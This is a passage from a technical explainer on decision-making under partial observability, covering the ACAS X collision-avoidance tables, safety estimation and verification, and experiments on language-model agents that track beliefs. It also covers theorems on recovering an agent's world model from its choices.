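In the repeated tiger problem, this shortcut can work well. QMDP assumes the agent will see the tiger on the next step, so every action leads to the same future. The agent therefore opens a door once the expected reward, 110p − 100, exceeds the −1 for listening, which happens at a belief of 0.9. With 85% accurate hearing, it opens a door at a lead of two, which is optimal. With 65% accurate hearing, the threshold is still 0.9, so it opens at a lead of four instead of five and picks the tiger's door 7.8% of the time instead of 4.3%. The shortcut fails completely if the agent may also wait in silence for a reward of −0.5.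 QMDP treats waiting as equal to listening except for its higher immediate reward, so the agent waits forever.

QMDP does not count the value of information an action might provide. This matters less for an airliner, because new measurements arrive every second whatever advisory the crew receive. It could matter more for a drone that tracks other aircraft by camera, because a turn may help it judge how far away another aircraft is.

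ACAS X also penalises some advisories during the lookup to handle requirements that are hard to build into the MDP. If two equipped aircraft meet, for example, one aircraft's system chooses its advisory first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The other system then heavily penalises every advisory that conflicts with the message. With several intruders, ACAS X calculates each advisory's value against each intruder separately and chooses the advisory whose worst value is highest.

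### Estimating how often it fails

The usual measure of failure is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so lower is better.

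To estimate these probabilities, researchers simulate encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft fly near each other. Lincoln Laboratory fitted such a model to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of the model generates the starting positions and speeds, and another generates their changes from moment to moment. The model is more detailed than the one used to compute the table, so the simulations can expose some of the table's simplifications.

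Kochenderfer and colleagues also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts. Across their tests, they reported 40% fewer alerts overall, and a risk ratio of 0.048 for ACAS X against 0.090 for TCAS. The change in alerts varied greatly by type of encounter:

| Type of encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Level flight, 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
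| Levelling off, 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because the model used to compute the table did not include them. Two aircraft descending side by side look dangerous if the state does not include the fact that each is heading for its own runway. Dynamic programming cannot correct this omission, since it finds the best policy for the model it is given. A special mode, ACAS Xo, now handles such approaches.

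Risk ratios also depend on the other aircraft's equipment and crew. In earlier simulations, TCAS cut the risk by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft had it, and by about 62 if both had it and both crews followed its advisories.

Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes many simulations. It would take about three billion runs without a near mid-air collision to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of one is no higher than one in a billion. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by generating dangerous encounters more often and giving each a smaller weight. If a kind of encounter is a thousand times as common in the simulation as in the model, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

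Flight tests cannot replace these simulations. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in its two main development tests. Even 279 random encounters without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1%. The team used the flights to check the simulator, collect pilots' reactions and find faults. Another trial, lasting nine months in ordinary US airspace, led to changes in the traffic alerts and in how the system tracked other aircraft.

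### Standards and the Washington collision

RTCA, which develops US avionics standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020, but *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) reported that nobody had applied for certification by September 2023. A European Union regulation (2025) lets airliners carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS. As of June 2026, no airline had deployed ACAS X, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). Cam Morast of the manufacturer ACSS told AIN that it would probably not appear on airliners until 2035 to 2040, because the FAA will require it only on entirely new aircraft types. ACSS plans to certify the drone version in 2027 and the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, around 2029.

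The low-altitude collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, has added pressure to move faster. The airliner's TCAS issued a traffic alert about 20 seconds beforehand but no resolution advisory, because it suppresses those below 900 feet in descent to avoid nuisance alerts. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presented simulations for the US National Transportation Safety Board showing that ACAS Xa would have issued its traffic alert eight seconds earlier. But ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits, so it would not have issued an instruction to climb or descend either.

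When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in the simulation, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with a prototype of ACAS Xr reduced the risk by more than 50% without any change to the airliner. The table's optimality was of little use because a separate rule blocked every manoeuvre it could have recommended. A lower limit would probably cause more nuisance alerts near airports, and the Board has asked the FAA to study whether lowering it would be safe.

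### What a proof can cover

Simulation can miss a failure that no sampled encounter triggers. Formal verification proves that a property holds in every case covered by its assumptions. It became especially relevant to ACAS X when researchers compressed the tables into neural networks to save memory. A network only approximates the table, so it can give bad advice where the table does not. Katz and colleagues describe these networks as one of the first applications of neural network verification.

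One example of a property to check is that the network should always recommend an upward manoeuvre if both aircraft are flying level and the intruder is below. The condition about level flight matters because, in the plots by Kochenderfer and colleagues, an aircraft already climbing towards an intruder's altitude from below should sometimes keep climbing, as it has no time to level off and pass underneath. The optimal policy also issues no advisory when a collision is imminent and no manoeuvre can still help. A verifier would report both situations as counterexamples to a carelessly worded property, although the policy is behaving correctly.

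Even a well-chosen property usually covers only the network's advice for a particular input. If the sensors report an intruder below the aircraft when it is above, a network proven to satisfy the property can still recommend a climb into it.

### How wrong the sensor model can be

The accuracy of a belief depends on the sensor model used to compute it. Katz and colleagues note that estimates of another aircraft's direction have errors that persist over time. A POMDP whose state includes only the positions and speeds of the aircraft treats these errors as independent, so repeated readings make the system too confident. In the tiger problem, if a wrong sound always repeated itself, three matching sounds would carry no more information than one. An agent that waited for three more sounds from one side than the other would then open the tiger's door 15% of the time instead of 0.5%.

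Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, ask how much error of this kind a finished policy can tolerate. They call this the Policy Observation Robustness Problem. Let O₀ be the sensor model used in the design and Δ the largest acceptable loss of value. The task is to find the largest δ such that

V(O₀) − V(O) ≤ Δ

for every sensor model O whose probabilities each differ from those in O₀ by at most δ. Here V(O) is the expected return of the fixed policy when the true sensor model is O. Observations that are impossible under O₀ must stay impossible, and possible ones must stay possible.

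The agent that listens until its lead reaches three has a net value of 5.2 when its hearing is 85% accurate. Its value falls to zero when accuracy drops to 74.4%, so δ is about 0.106 if the designer can accept losing all of that value. At 74.4% accuracy, the agent opens the tiger's door 3.9% of the time, about seven times as often as at 85%, but it still calculates the risk as 0.5%.

The problem has a "sticky" variant, in which the error can depend on the state and action but stays the same throughout, and a "non-sticky" variant, in which it can also depend on the history. The difference matters in an example with a rover that must either cross a sandy corridor or take a longer, safe route, but not for the tiger agent with a given δ, since a wrong sound is harmful whatever the agent has heard before.

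The rover can cross sand that is large-grained and smooth or small-grained and angular, but it gets stuck in the other two kinds. It measures the grain size first and then the texture. When the sand is large-grained and angular, the rover should take the long route. If it measures the size correctly but mistakes the texture for smooth, it enters the corridor and gets stuck. If it gets both measurements wrong, it still takes the long route, because it believes the sand is small-grained and smooth, which it can't cross either.

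If each measurement is right 90% of the time, the rover reaches its target with probability 0.82. If each probability can shift by 0.1, the worst sticky error reduces this to 0.68. The worst non-sticky error reduces it to about 0.64, by making the texture reading less reliable after a correct size measurement and more reliable after a wrong one. The non-sticky variant allows every sticky error and others besides, so its tolerance δ is never larger than the sticky variant's and can be used as a cautious answer to the sticky problem.

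Kraske and colleagues' algorithm, Robust Interval Search, works because allowing larger errors can never improve the worst case. It tests a value of δ halfway between one known to be safe and one known to be unsafe, then repeats the test on the half that contains the boundary. Ten tests locate δ to within 0.001. Finding the worst sensor model in each test is the hard part. For a policy with finite memory, the non-sticky variant needs to track only the policy's memory state, not the full history, and takes polynomial time. For the sticky variant, the proven upper bound on running time is exponential.

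Kraske and colleagues ran the method on problems with tens of thousands of states, including case studies from robotics, medicine and operations research. The guarantees assume that values are calculated exactly, but the implementations approximate them. ACAS Xu is one of the paper's motivating examples, but its table has millions of states, far more than the problems the paper solves. The method also does not cover a sensor that produces readings to which the original model assigned zero probability. The non-sticky variant allows persistent errors, but a sound that always repeated itself would require a δ of about 0.85, far more than the tiger agent can tolerate.

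### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system could fail. It treats the random events in a simulator, such as an intruder's accelerations, as actions that a reinforcement learning program chooses. The program earns reward for causing a failure and loses reward for relying on improbable events. Katz and colleagues list aircraft collision avoidance among its earliest uses, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars and language models.

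The most likely failure is helpful for diagnosis but does not give the total risk. The most likely failure for the tiger agent that waits for a lead of three is hearing three wrong sounds in a row, which has a probability of 0.34%. Its total probability of opening the tiger's door is 0.55%, because longer sequences that include some correct sounds can also mislead it.

*Backward Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Yildiz, Yel and colleagues, 2026) searches in the opposite direction. It starts from a belief in which the system has reached an unsafe outcome, then works back through the beliefs that could have led there under the system's policy. The search maps the beliefs from which failure has a non-negligible probability, and it found such beliefs in tests on grid worlds and simulated driving. A system could use them to warn of danger while it runs, which other researchers do with Markov chains learned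 from past runs. Its designers could also use them to retrain the policy where it is weakest.

A map like this is useful only if some beliefs are riskier than others. In the tiger problem with a correct sensor model, all beliefs are equally risky. The agent keeps listening until it is 99.5% sure, so its chance of eventually opening the tiger's door is 0.5% whatever its current lead. An aircraft cannot wait until it is that sure, and the same uncertainty about an intruder's altitude is more dangerous ten seconds before a possible collision than thirty seconds before.

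## Language-model agents that cannot see the whole state

ACAS X computes its belief with a filter that engineers wrote, but an agent built on a large language model, a network that learns to predict text, usually has no such filter. The model reads a transcript of what has happened so far and writes the next action. Researchers often describe these agents as POMDPs, which raises the question of how well a transcript can substitute for a belief.

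### A web shop as a POMDP

WebShop is a simulated online shop for testing such agents. The agent receives an instruction that describes a product, then searches and clicks through the shop's pages until it buys something. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, and Xu and Fekri (2026), in *NeSyFS*, both treat the task as a POMDP:

- The hidden state is everything about the shop and the visit that affects what happens next, including the details of products the agent has not opened.
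- An observation is the text of the current page.
- An action is a search in the agent's own words or a click on something the page offers.
- The reward comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1, depending on how well the purchase matches the instruction. An agent that runs out of steps without buying anything gets 0.

An exact belief would assign a probability to every catalogue consistent with the pages seen so far, which is too much to compute, so the model works from its prompt instead. In Luo and colleagues' version, the prompt contains the instruction, the past actions, the current page and the available actions. They call this the "decision state", but it is a record of the agent's history, and the hidden state remains unknown.

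### What a transcript can lose

A full transcript contains all the evidence that goes into the belief, but the model has to work out what that evidence implies at every step. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) points out that two transcripts can imply the same belief and still lead a model to different actions. In the tiger problem, the sound sequences left-left-right and left-right-left both make it 85% likely that the tiger is on the left. An optimal agent does the same thing after either sequence, but a language model may not, because it receives two different texts.

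Models can read only so much text, so designers drop the oldest entries in the transcript or have the model summarise them. Both methods can lose evidence the agent needs. Suppose the agent has heard the tiger three times on the left and then once on the right. It should believe with 97% probability that the tiger is on the left, but if it keeps only the last two sounds, that probability falls to 50%. A summary such as "the tiger is probably on the left" omits how many more sounds came from the left than from the right. The agent should keep listening if the difference is one and open a door if it is three, but the summary fits both cases.

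Chattopadhayay and Halder measured the first effect in a simulated attack on a network of six machines. Each machine is either vulnerable or hardened, and scans are sometimes wrong. They compared GPT-4o's choices across 24 pairs of histories, where both histories in a pair should lead to the same belief. They scored the difference in choices from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap). When GPT-4o kept track of its belief in words, the median difference was 0.04, but the upper quartile was 0.69. When it received the exact probabilities, the median was 0 and the upper quartile was 0.23. An agent that saw only the latest scan had a median and upper quartile of 0, so consistency alone does not show that an agent decides well.

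Xu and Fekri tested how the form of the record affects a model's judgements. They asked GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini whether individual actions served the task, and counted the mistakes against human labels. The models saw either the full transcript, a summary written by the model, or a structured memory. The structured memory lists facts, such as which object is in which room, without assigning them probabilities, and the program deletes outdated entries.

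| Record shown to the model | Household tasks | WebShop | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 57 / 82 | 87 / 113 | 95 / 135 |
| Summary | 52 / 77 | 89 / 110 | 89 / 125 |
| Structured memory | 42 / 58 | 61 / 72 | 77 / 91 |

*Mistakes by GPT-5 / GPT-5-mini.*

The summaries did little better than the transcripts. Xu and Fekri argue that transcripts distract the model with irrelevant text, while summaries leave out information it needs.

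### The Belief-State Engine on the tiger puzzle

Chattopadhayay and Halder propose computing the belief outside the language model. Their Belief-State Engine is a separate program that stores the probability of each state and updates it by Bayes' rule. At every step it starts a fresh conversation and shows the language model only the current probabilities, the possible actions and the rewards. They prove that such an agent follows a valid policy for the belief MDP. The theorem does not show that the policy is good, since an agent that always opens the left door also satisfies it. They later acknowledge this limit, although their abstract says the agent inherits the optimality guarantees of POMDP theory.

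They tested the idea with GPT-4o on 40 games of the tiger puzzle, with a discount factor of 0.95 and at most 20 steps per game. The agent hears one free sound before its first move, and the game ends when it opens a door. One baseline, the reactive agent, sees only the latest sound. The other, the verbal tracker, sees its previous summary, the latest action and the latest sound, and writes its belief in words.

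| | Reactive agent | Verbal tracker | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with the right door | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Mean discounted return | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| 95% confidence interval | −25.75 to 1.75 | −25.75 to 1.75 | −4.41 to 8.24 |
| Average number of listens | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Brier score | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.234 |
| Log loss | 0.509 | 0.693 | 0.367 |

Both baselines opened a door on the first move of every game. The agent with the engine usually listened first, and it chose the wrong door a quarter as often as the baselines did. The paper reports that only this agent's confidence interval excludes zero, but all three intervals include zero.

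The Brier score and the log loss measure calibration, or how well the stated probabilities match the truth, and lower is better. For the Belief-State Engine, they measure the filter's calibration, since GPT-4o does not produce the probabilities. The tracker's scores are exactly those of a 50–50 belief, but it must have used the sound, because it chose the right door 80% of the time. The protocol records an unreadable summary as 50–50, which may explain the discrepancy.

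In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran three ablations on 25 games each and reran the standard version for comparison.

| Version | Right door | Mean return | Average listens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 of 25 | −9.23 | 1.28 |
| No prediction step | 23 of 25 | −0.19 | 1.40 |
| No correction step | 1 of 25 | −16.08 | 19.04 |
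| More random text generation | 21 of 25 | −8.83 | 1.00 |

Without the correction step, the belief stays at 50% whatever the agent hears, and 23 of the 25 games ended with the agent still listening. Removing the prediction step should change nothing, because the tiger does not move while the agent listens. The gap between −0.19 and −9.23 therefore measures GPT-4o's randomness.

The repeat of the standard version is a reason for caution about the main result. It used the same prompt and 25 of the same 40 games, with the same tiger positions and sounds. The first run had two failures in 40 games and the repeat had four in 25, so at least two successes turned into failures. The average return fell from 3.06 to −9.23, close to the baselines' score. An agent that always waited for a lead of two would have less than a 1% chance of failing four or more times in 25 games, so GPT-4o probably opened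 some doors too early even with the correct probabilities available.

### Was the comparison fair?

The engine's filter uses the true model of the puzzle, including the 85% accuracy of the hearing, but the baselines' prompts omit this figure. If the hearing were perfect, opening a door at once would be the right choice, and GPT-4o's prompt contained no indication that the hearing was imperfect.

Memory cannot explain the baselines' failures either. They acted after a single sound, when the latest observation and the full transcript contain the same evidence. The agent with the engine had that evidence plus the number 0.85. The experiment shows that this number helps, but it provides little evidence about whether a belief is better than a transcript.

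The reactive agent could not have scored well. Any rule that uses only the latest sound earns at most −6.5 on average, because one sound can never make the agent more than 85% sure. Its score of −12.00 was also slightly unlucky, since it opened the wrong door eight times instead of the expected six.

Under the prompt, the agent must also choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward, which means opening a door once its belief exceeds 0.9. An agent that follows this instruction exactly listens at 0.85 and opens at 0.97, and it averages about 4.5 per game in this version. The best policy waits for a lead of three and averages about 5.0. The short-sighted instruction comes this close only because the penalty for finding the tiger is so large. If the penalty were 40 instead of 100, an agent following the same instruction would open a door after the free sound and average 2.5, while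 waiting for a lead of two would average about 6.2.

Given the belief, a few lines of ordinary code could play the game. QMDP, for instance, would wait for a lead of three here. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to include QMDP and ReAct, a common design in which the model sees a running log of its reasoning, actions and observations. ReAct would have directly tested the transcript against the belief. Because of cost, they ran only two of the six baselines and three of the ten ablations that the abstract announces, and they did not run the replication on an open-weights model.

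The engine had no clear advantage on the network task. The verbal tracker had the highest average return, 7.87, compared with −2.80 for the engine and −5.40 for the reactive agent, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

### When the information is there but the choice is wrong

GPT-4o's early door openings suggest that a correct belief does not guarantee a sensible action. Luo and colleagues studied this gap between belief and action inside Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple linear formula, or readout, on the models' activations (the numbers a network computes while processing text) to predict how good each available action was.

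One task was a five-by-five grid with obstacles, in which the agent sees only the four neighbouring squares. The value of a move depends on the remaining distance to the goal, given the part of the map the agent has seen. The other task was WebShop, where the estimated value of clicking on a product was the average final reward after the model continued from that click 40 times.

In the grid, the readout identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 58% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 38% for GPT-OSS-20B and 34% for Qwen2.5-32B. The reverse happened in under 2% of cases. In WebShop, the readout was right 80% to 84% of the time, while the models' own choices were right 49% to 55% of the time.

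A readout like this shows that the activations contain enough information to rank the actions, but not that the model ranked them itself and then ignored the ranking, because the researchers trained the readout on the correct values. Luo and colleagues therefore also changed the activations. Pushing them in the direction the readout uses had little consistent effect on the model's choices. A second method, Natural Value Transport, worked better. It learns how activations differ between situations with different action values, then adds that difference while the model runs.

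With this steering, the success rate on 100 test mazes rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. The average WebShop reward also rose for all three models, with the largest gain for Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.36 to 0.45. Much of what these agents needed was already available inside the model, so a better record of the state would not necessarily have helped them.

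### Learning the POMDP from observations

The Belief-State Engine needs someone to supply the transition and observation probabilities, and its guarantees lapse if these are wrong. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, use a language model to write the POMDP itself. Their method, Pinductor, has four steps:

1. The model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, receives a description of the task, ten recorded demonstrations and a list of the variables that make up the state, such as the agent's position and the object it carries. It writes a program for the starting states, transitions, observations and rewards.
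2. A filter runs the program alongside the recorded actions and measures how closely the predicted observations match the real ones.
3. The model sees the score and the worst mismatches, and revises the program.
4. A planner chooses actions using one of the best programs and the belief that the filter computes from it.

The method has no access to the hidden states, but on five grid tasks it performed about as well as an earlier method that has it. The revisions were essential, since a program written in a single attempt won 8% of games on a task with lava and 5% on one with four rooms, compared with 83% and 80% for the full method.

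A small error in the learned model can still make an agent fail. In a block-stacking task, Pinductor won 60% of games, while the method with access to hidden states won all of them. Six and colleagues traced part of the gap to the rule for what the gripper does at the end of the row, which the demonstrations did not determine. The language model was also inconsistent. When they sent it the same request fifty times, it returned an exactly correct program for this task 36% of the time. On the harder Minesweeper boards, even the true model failed with their filter and planner, so a correct POMDP is not always enough.

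### How much a wrong belief costs

Majumdar (2026), in *Sparsity Is Necessary*, gives a bound on the value an agent loses when its belief is wrong. The theorem is about agents that choose among a very large number of tools, and it has a separate term for the error in learning which tools matter. The part due to the belief is at most

[ Lᵣ / (1 − γ) + γ Rₘₐₓ Lₚ / (1 − γ)² ] × ε

Here ε is the largest difference between the agent's belief and the correct one at any step, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all states. Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward or penalty. Lᵣ and Lₚ limit how quickly the expected reward and the distribution of the next belief can change with the current belief.

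In the repeated tiger problem with γ = 0.95, Rₘₐₓ is 100 and Lᵣ is 55, so the bound is (1,100 + 38,000 Lₚ) × ε. Returns in this game always lie between −2,000 and 200, so no agent can lose more than 2,200. If Lₚ were 1, the bound would exceed 2,200, and so be vacuous, once the agent's probability for the tiger was off by about 0.03 (for example, 0.88 instead of 0.85).

No finite Lₚ exists for listening, so the theorem, read literally, does not apply to the tiger problem. Suppose two agents start with beliefs of 0.50 and 0.51 that the tiger is on the left, and both hear it there. Their new beliefs are 0.850 and 0.855. Under the theorem's condition, any two different beliefs are entirely distinct outcomes, so the agents' futures count as completely different however close their starting beliefs were.

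Alpha vectors give a more useful bound for a single decision. If an agent picks a plan using a wrong belief, another plan can be better at the correct belief by at most the difference in slope between the two plans' lines times the error in the belief. With one step left, the line for listening is flat and the line for opening a door has a slope of 110. If the correct belief is 0.85 and the agent believes 0.95, it opens a door, which has an expected value of −6.5 instead of the −1 from listening. The loss of 5.5 is within the bound of 110 × 0.1 = 11. If the agent believes 0.89, it still listens and loses nothing, because a belief error reduces the value only when it changes the action.

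### Do stronger models need a separate belief?

A capable model may track the state well enough from the transcript. Luo and colleagues found some support for this even in their small models. A linear readout could recover with very high accuracy the part of the maze the agent had seen, and the models encoded their surroundings precisely even while going in circles.

An agent can also act well without an internal copy of the belief. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, on tasks that included the tiger problem. Networks trained only on reward could reach optimal policies even though their internal states were not equivalent to the Bayesian belief. But they struggled with tasks that required seeking out information, such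 as giving up some reward to learn which of ten options was best. Networks that also learned to predict their next observations and rewards solved these tasks.

Newer language models do well when tracking the state mostly means remembering past observations. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B look for a coin in a nine-room building with unknown connections. The models saw every past action and observation, and when they planned only from what they had observed, they made very few failed moves. But the observations in this task are never wrong, so the models did not have to weigh conflicting evidence as the tiger agent does.

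The models handled probabilities less well. In another version, the prompt included statistics, such as one room lying west of another 83% of the time, and the models had to fill in the missing connections and plan the whole route. Huang and colleagues found that the models treated these statistics almost as facts. The set-up encouraged this to some extent, because some of the agents wrote down their assumptions in a planning language that cannot directly express an 83% chance.

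Other results favour keeping a separate record of the state. In experiments by Six and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored nearly zero on three of the five grid tasks when it chose actions directly from the history. Those three included the two tasks on which programs it had written and revised won at least 80% of games. Part of that difference is due to the planner, which the direct agent lacked. In Xu and Fekri's comparison, replacing the transcript with structured memory reduced GPT-5-mini's mistakes by 29% to 36% and GPT-5's by 19% to 30%. The stronger model gained less, as one would expect if better models need less help.

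Larger models do not always do better, either. In WebShop without steering, Qwen2.5-32B earned an average reward of 0.29, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B earned 0.51, largely because the larger model often kept browsing until it ran out of steps. The tiger results also come from an old model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A fairer test would give a current frontier model the full transcript and tell it how accurate its listening is, but none of these studies did so.

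## Recovering an agent's model of the world from its choices

Luo and colleagues read information out of a network's activations, which requires access to the agent's internals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that observing an agent's choices is sufficient if the agent comes close to the best possible success rate on enough multi-step goals. An observer can then work out the transition probabilities of the agent's environment by giving it different goals and watching its first action.

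The theorem bears on an old dispute in AI about whether capable agents need a model of the world or can manage with learned reactions. The results on belief MDPs don't settle it, because they show that an agent can act optimally using its belief but don't show that it needs one.

### The theorem

The environment is an MDP without rewards, with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can reach every state from every other. This last condition excludes environments with irreversible steps, which a later section covers. The agent sees the state and does not randomise.

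The agent receives a goal instead of rewards. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. These simple goals can be combined as sub-goals in a sequence, whose depth is the number of sub-goals it contains. A goal may also offer alternative sequences, and its width is the number of alternatives. For example, if a robot must either repair a machine in six prescribed steps or find an engineer and report the fault, its goal has depth 6 and width 2.

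Suppose that, on every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.075. The bound shrinks as the depth n grows, so even an agent with a high δ must encode accurate probabilities if it keeps to that δ on deep enough goals. With the same P and n, the bound adds no information once δ exceeds 0.98, because an estimate between 0 and 1 cannot be off by more than 0.5.

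Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals concern only the next state, its choices place no limit on any transition probability, even if the agent performs perfectly. To reach a target in one step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

### Finding the switch

The machine from the first section breaks with probability 0.1 each time it runs fast. Suppose that a repair crew now fixes it after every breakdown, and an observer wants to find out what an agent knows about the risk. The observer offers a choice between two goals, both of which involve running the machine fast 50 times:

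- take the action "fast" first, then have at most k breakdowns in the 50 trials
- take the action "slow" first, then have more than k breakdowns in the 50 trials

The first action commits the agent to one of the two outcomes and does not count as a trial. Each trial adds two sub-goals, the attempt and its result, so 50 trials give a depth of 101.

| k | Chance of at most k breakdowns | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
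|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | More than k |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 | More than k |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.23 | At most k |

As the observer raises k from 0, an optimal agent switches its first action at k = 5, the median number of breakdowns. Dividing 5 by 50 gives an estimate of 0.10, which is exactly right, and the observer never has to run the machine to get it.

An agent with δ = 0.1 may pick the worse option only if that option's chance of success is at least 90% of the better option's. No row in the table has two chances that close, so this agent also switches at k = 5. An agent with δ = 0.5 may pick the worse option at k = 4 or k = 5, so its first switch can come at k = 4, 5 or 6, and the estimate lies between 0.08 and 0.12.

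The general bound comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that the switch lies within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average number of breakdowns. This bound is conservative. With 50 trials, δ = 0.1 and P near 0.5, the estimate is off by at most about 0.015, a fifth of the bound.

Rare events are harder to recover. If the machine broke only once in 1,000 runs, an optimal agent and an agent that thought breakdowns were impossible would both bet on no breakdowns in 50 trials. Their choices would first differ at about 700 trials, or a depth of about 1,400. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn low-probability transitions, although these include many of the accidents that matter most for safety.

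### Agents that violate the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned transition probabilities from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and planned with what it had learned. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents with more experience:

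| Steps of experience | Mean error, maximum depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals eventually stop reducing the error, probably because the remaining error is in the agents' own models. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. If it estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries, it will typically be off by about 0.03, which is close to the error in the last row. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered the agents' own models, including their errors. These agents were built with explicit models, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure but not whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

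### Randomising agents and simpler goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below ½. An agent that flips a coin between the two options always achieves at least half the best possible chance, so it satisfies δ = ½ while revealing nothing. Below that limit, the observer looks for the point at which the agent begins to favour the other action. With N trials, the error is at most

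√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.5, 50 trials and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that does not randomise. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of trials.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals on which the agent must do well. The original goals are very wide because 50 trials can turn out in about 10¹⁵ different orders, and each order is a separate alternative. For agents that do not randomise, goals with two alternatives (width 2) are enough, with an error that shrinks like log N/N. The observer asks the agent to choose between a run of breakdowns and a run of trials without any. An optimal agent prefers 21 trials without a breakdown to a single breakdown, because 0.9²¹ is about 0.109, which is greater than 0.1, but it prefers the single breakdown to 22 trials without one. This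 switch places the probability of a breakdown between 0.099 and 0.103.

One drawback of the simpler goals is that both options can be almost impossible, whereas the better option in the original either-or goals always has at least a 50% chance. For example, at P = 0.5, the chance of 50 identical results in a row is less than one in a quadrillion, so nobody could measure whether an agent comes within 10% of the best possible success rate.

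*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case condition with a limit on the agent's average regret, measured as a fraction of the best possible chance of success. The agent may fail completely on some goals, and it may randomise. The bound on the average error in the estimated transition probabilities includes a term that is always larger than the average regret and does not shrink with more trials. In an environment with 20 states, estimating every transition probability as zero gives an average error of 0.05, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action add up to 1. The bound is therefore informative in that environment only if average regret is below 5%.

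### When the agent cannot see the state

Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomising agents still holds when the agent receives only observations, even if every state looks the same. The goals still refer to the true states. Only the agent's first action requires knowledge of the transition probability. After that, the agent can move at random, since it will eventually reach the required state and try the required action as often as the goal demands. It may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has.

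This makes the result weaker than it sounds. An agent that cannot tell any states apart could not learn these probabilities from its observations, so it could satisfy the condition only by getting them some other way. Cifuentes points out that the conclusion fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

Nayebi shows that an agent's bets on future observations do not, in general, reveal the hidden transition probabilities. If the agent only has to bet on whether an event will happen, its choices may not even reveal its predictions. In the tiger problem, an agent that is 85% sure the tiger is on the left and one that is 97% sure would both bet on the left. To tell them apart, we can let each agent choose between that bet and a lottery with a known 90% chance of winning the same prize. The first agent should choose the lottery,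 and the second should choose the bet.

If the observer uses K evenly spaced lotteries and the agent's average regret is δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered predictions is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 1%, this limit rises to 0.15. The method recovers what the agent expects to observe, which is often what an observer of a POMDP agent needs to know.

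### How few agents qualify

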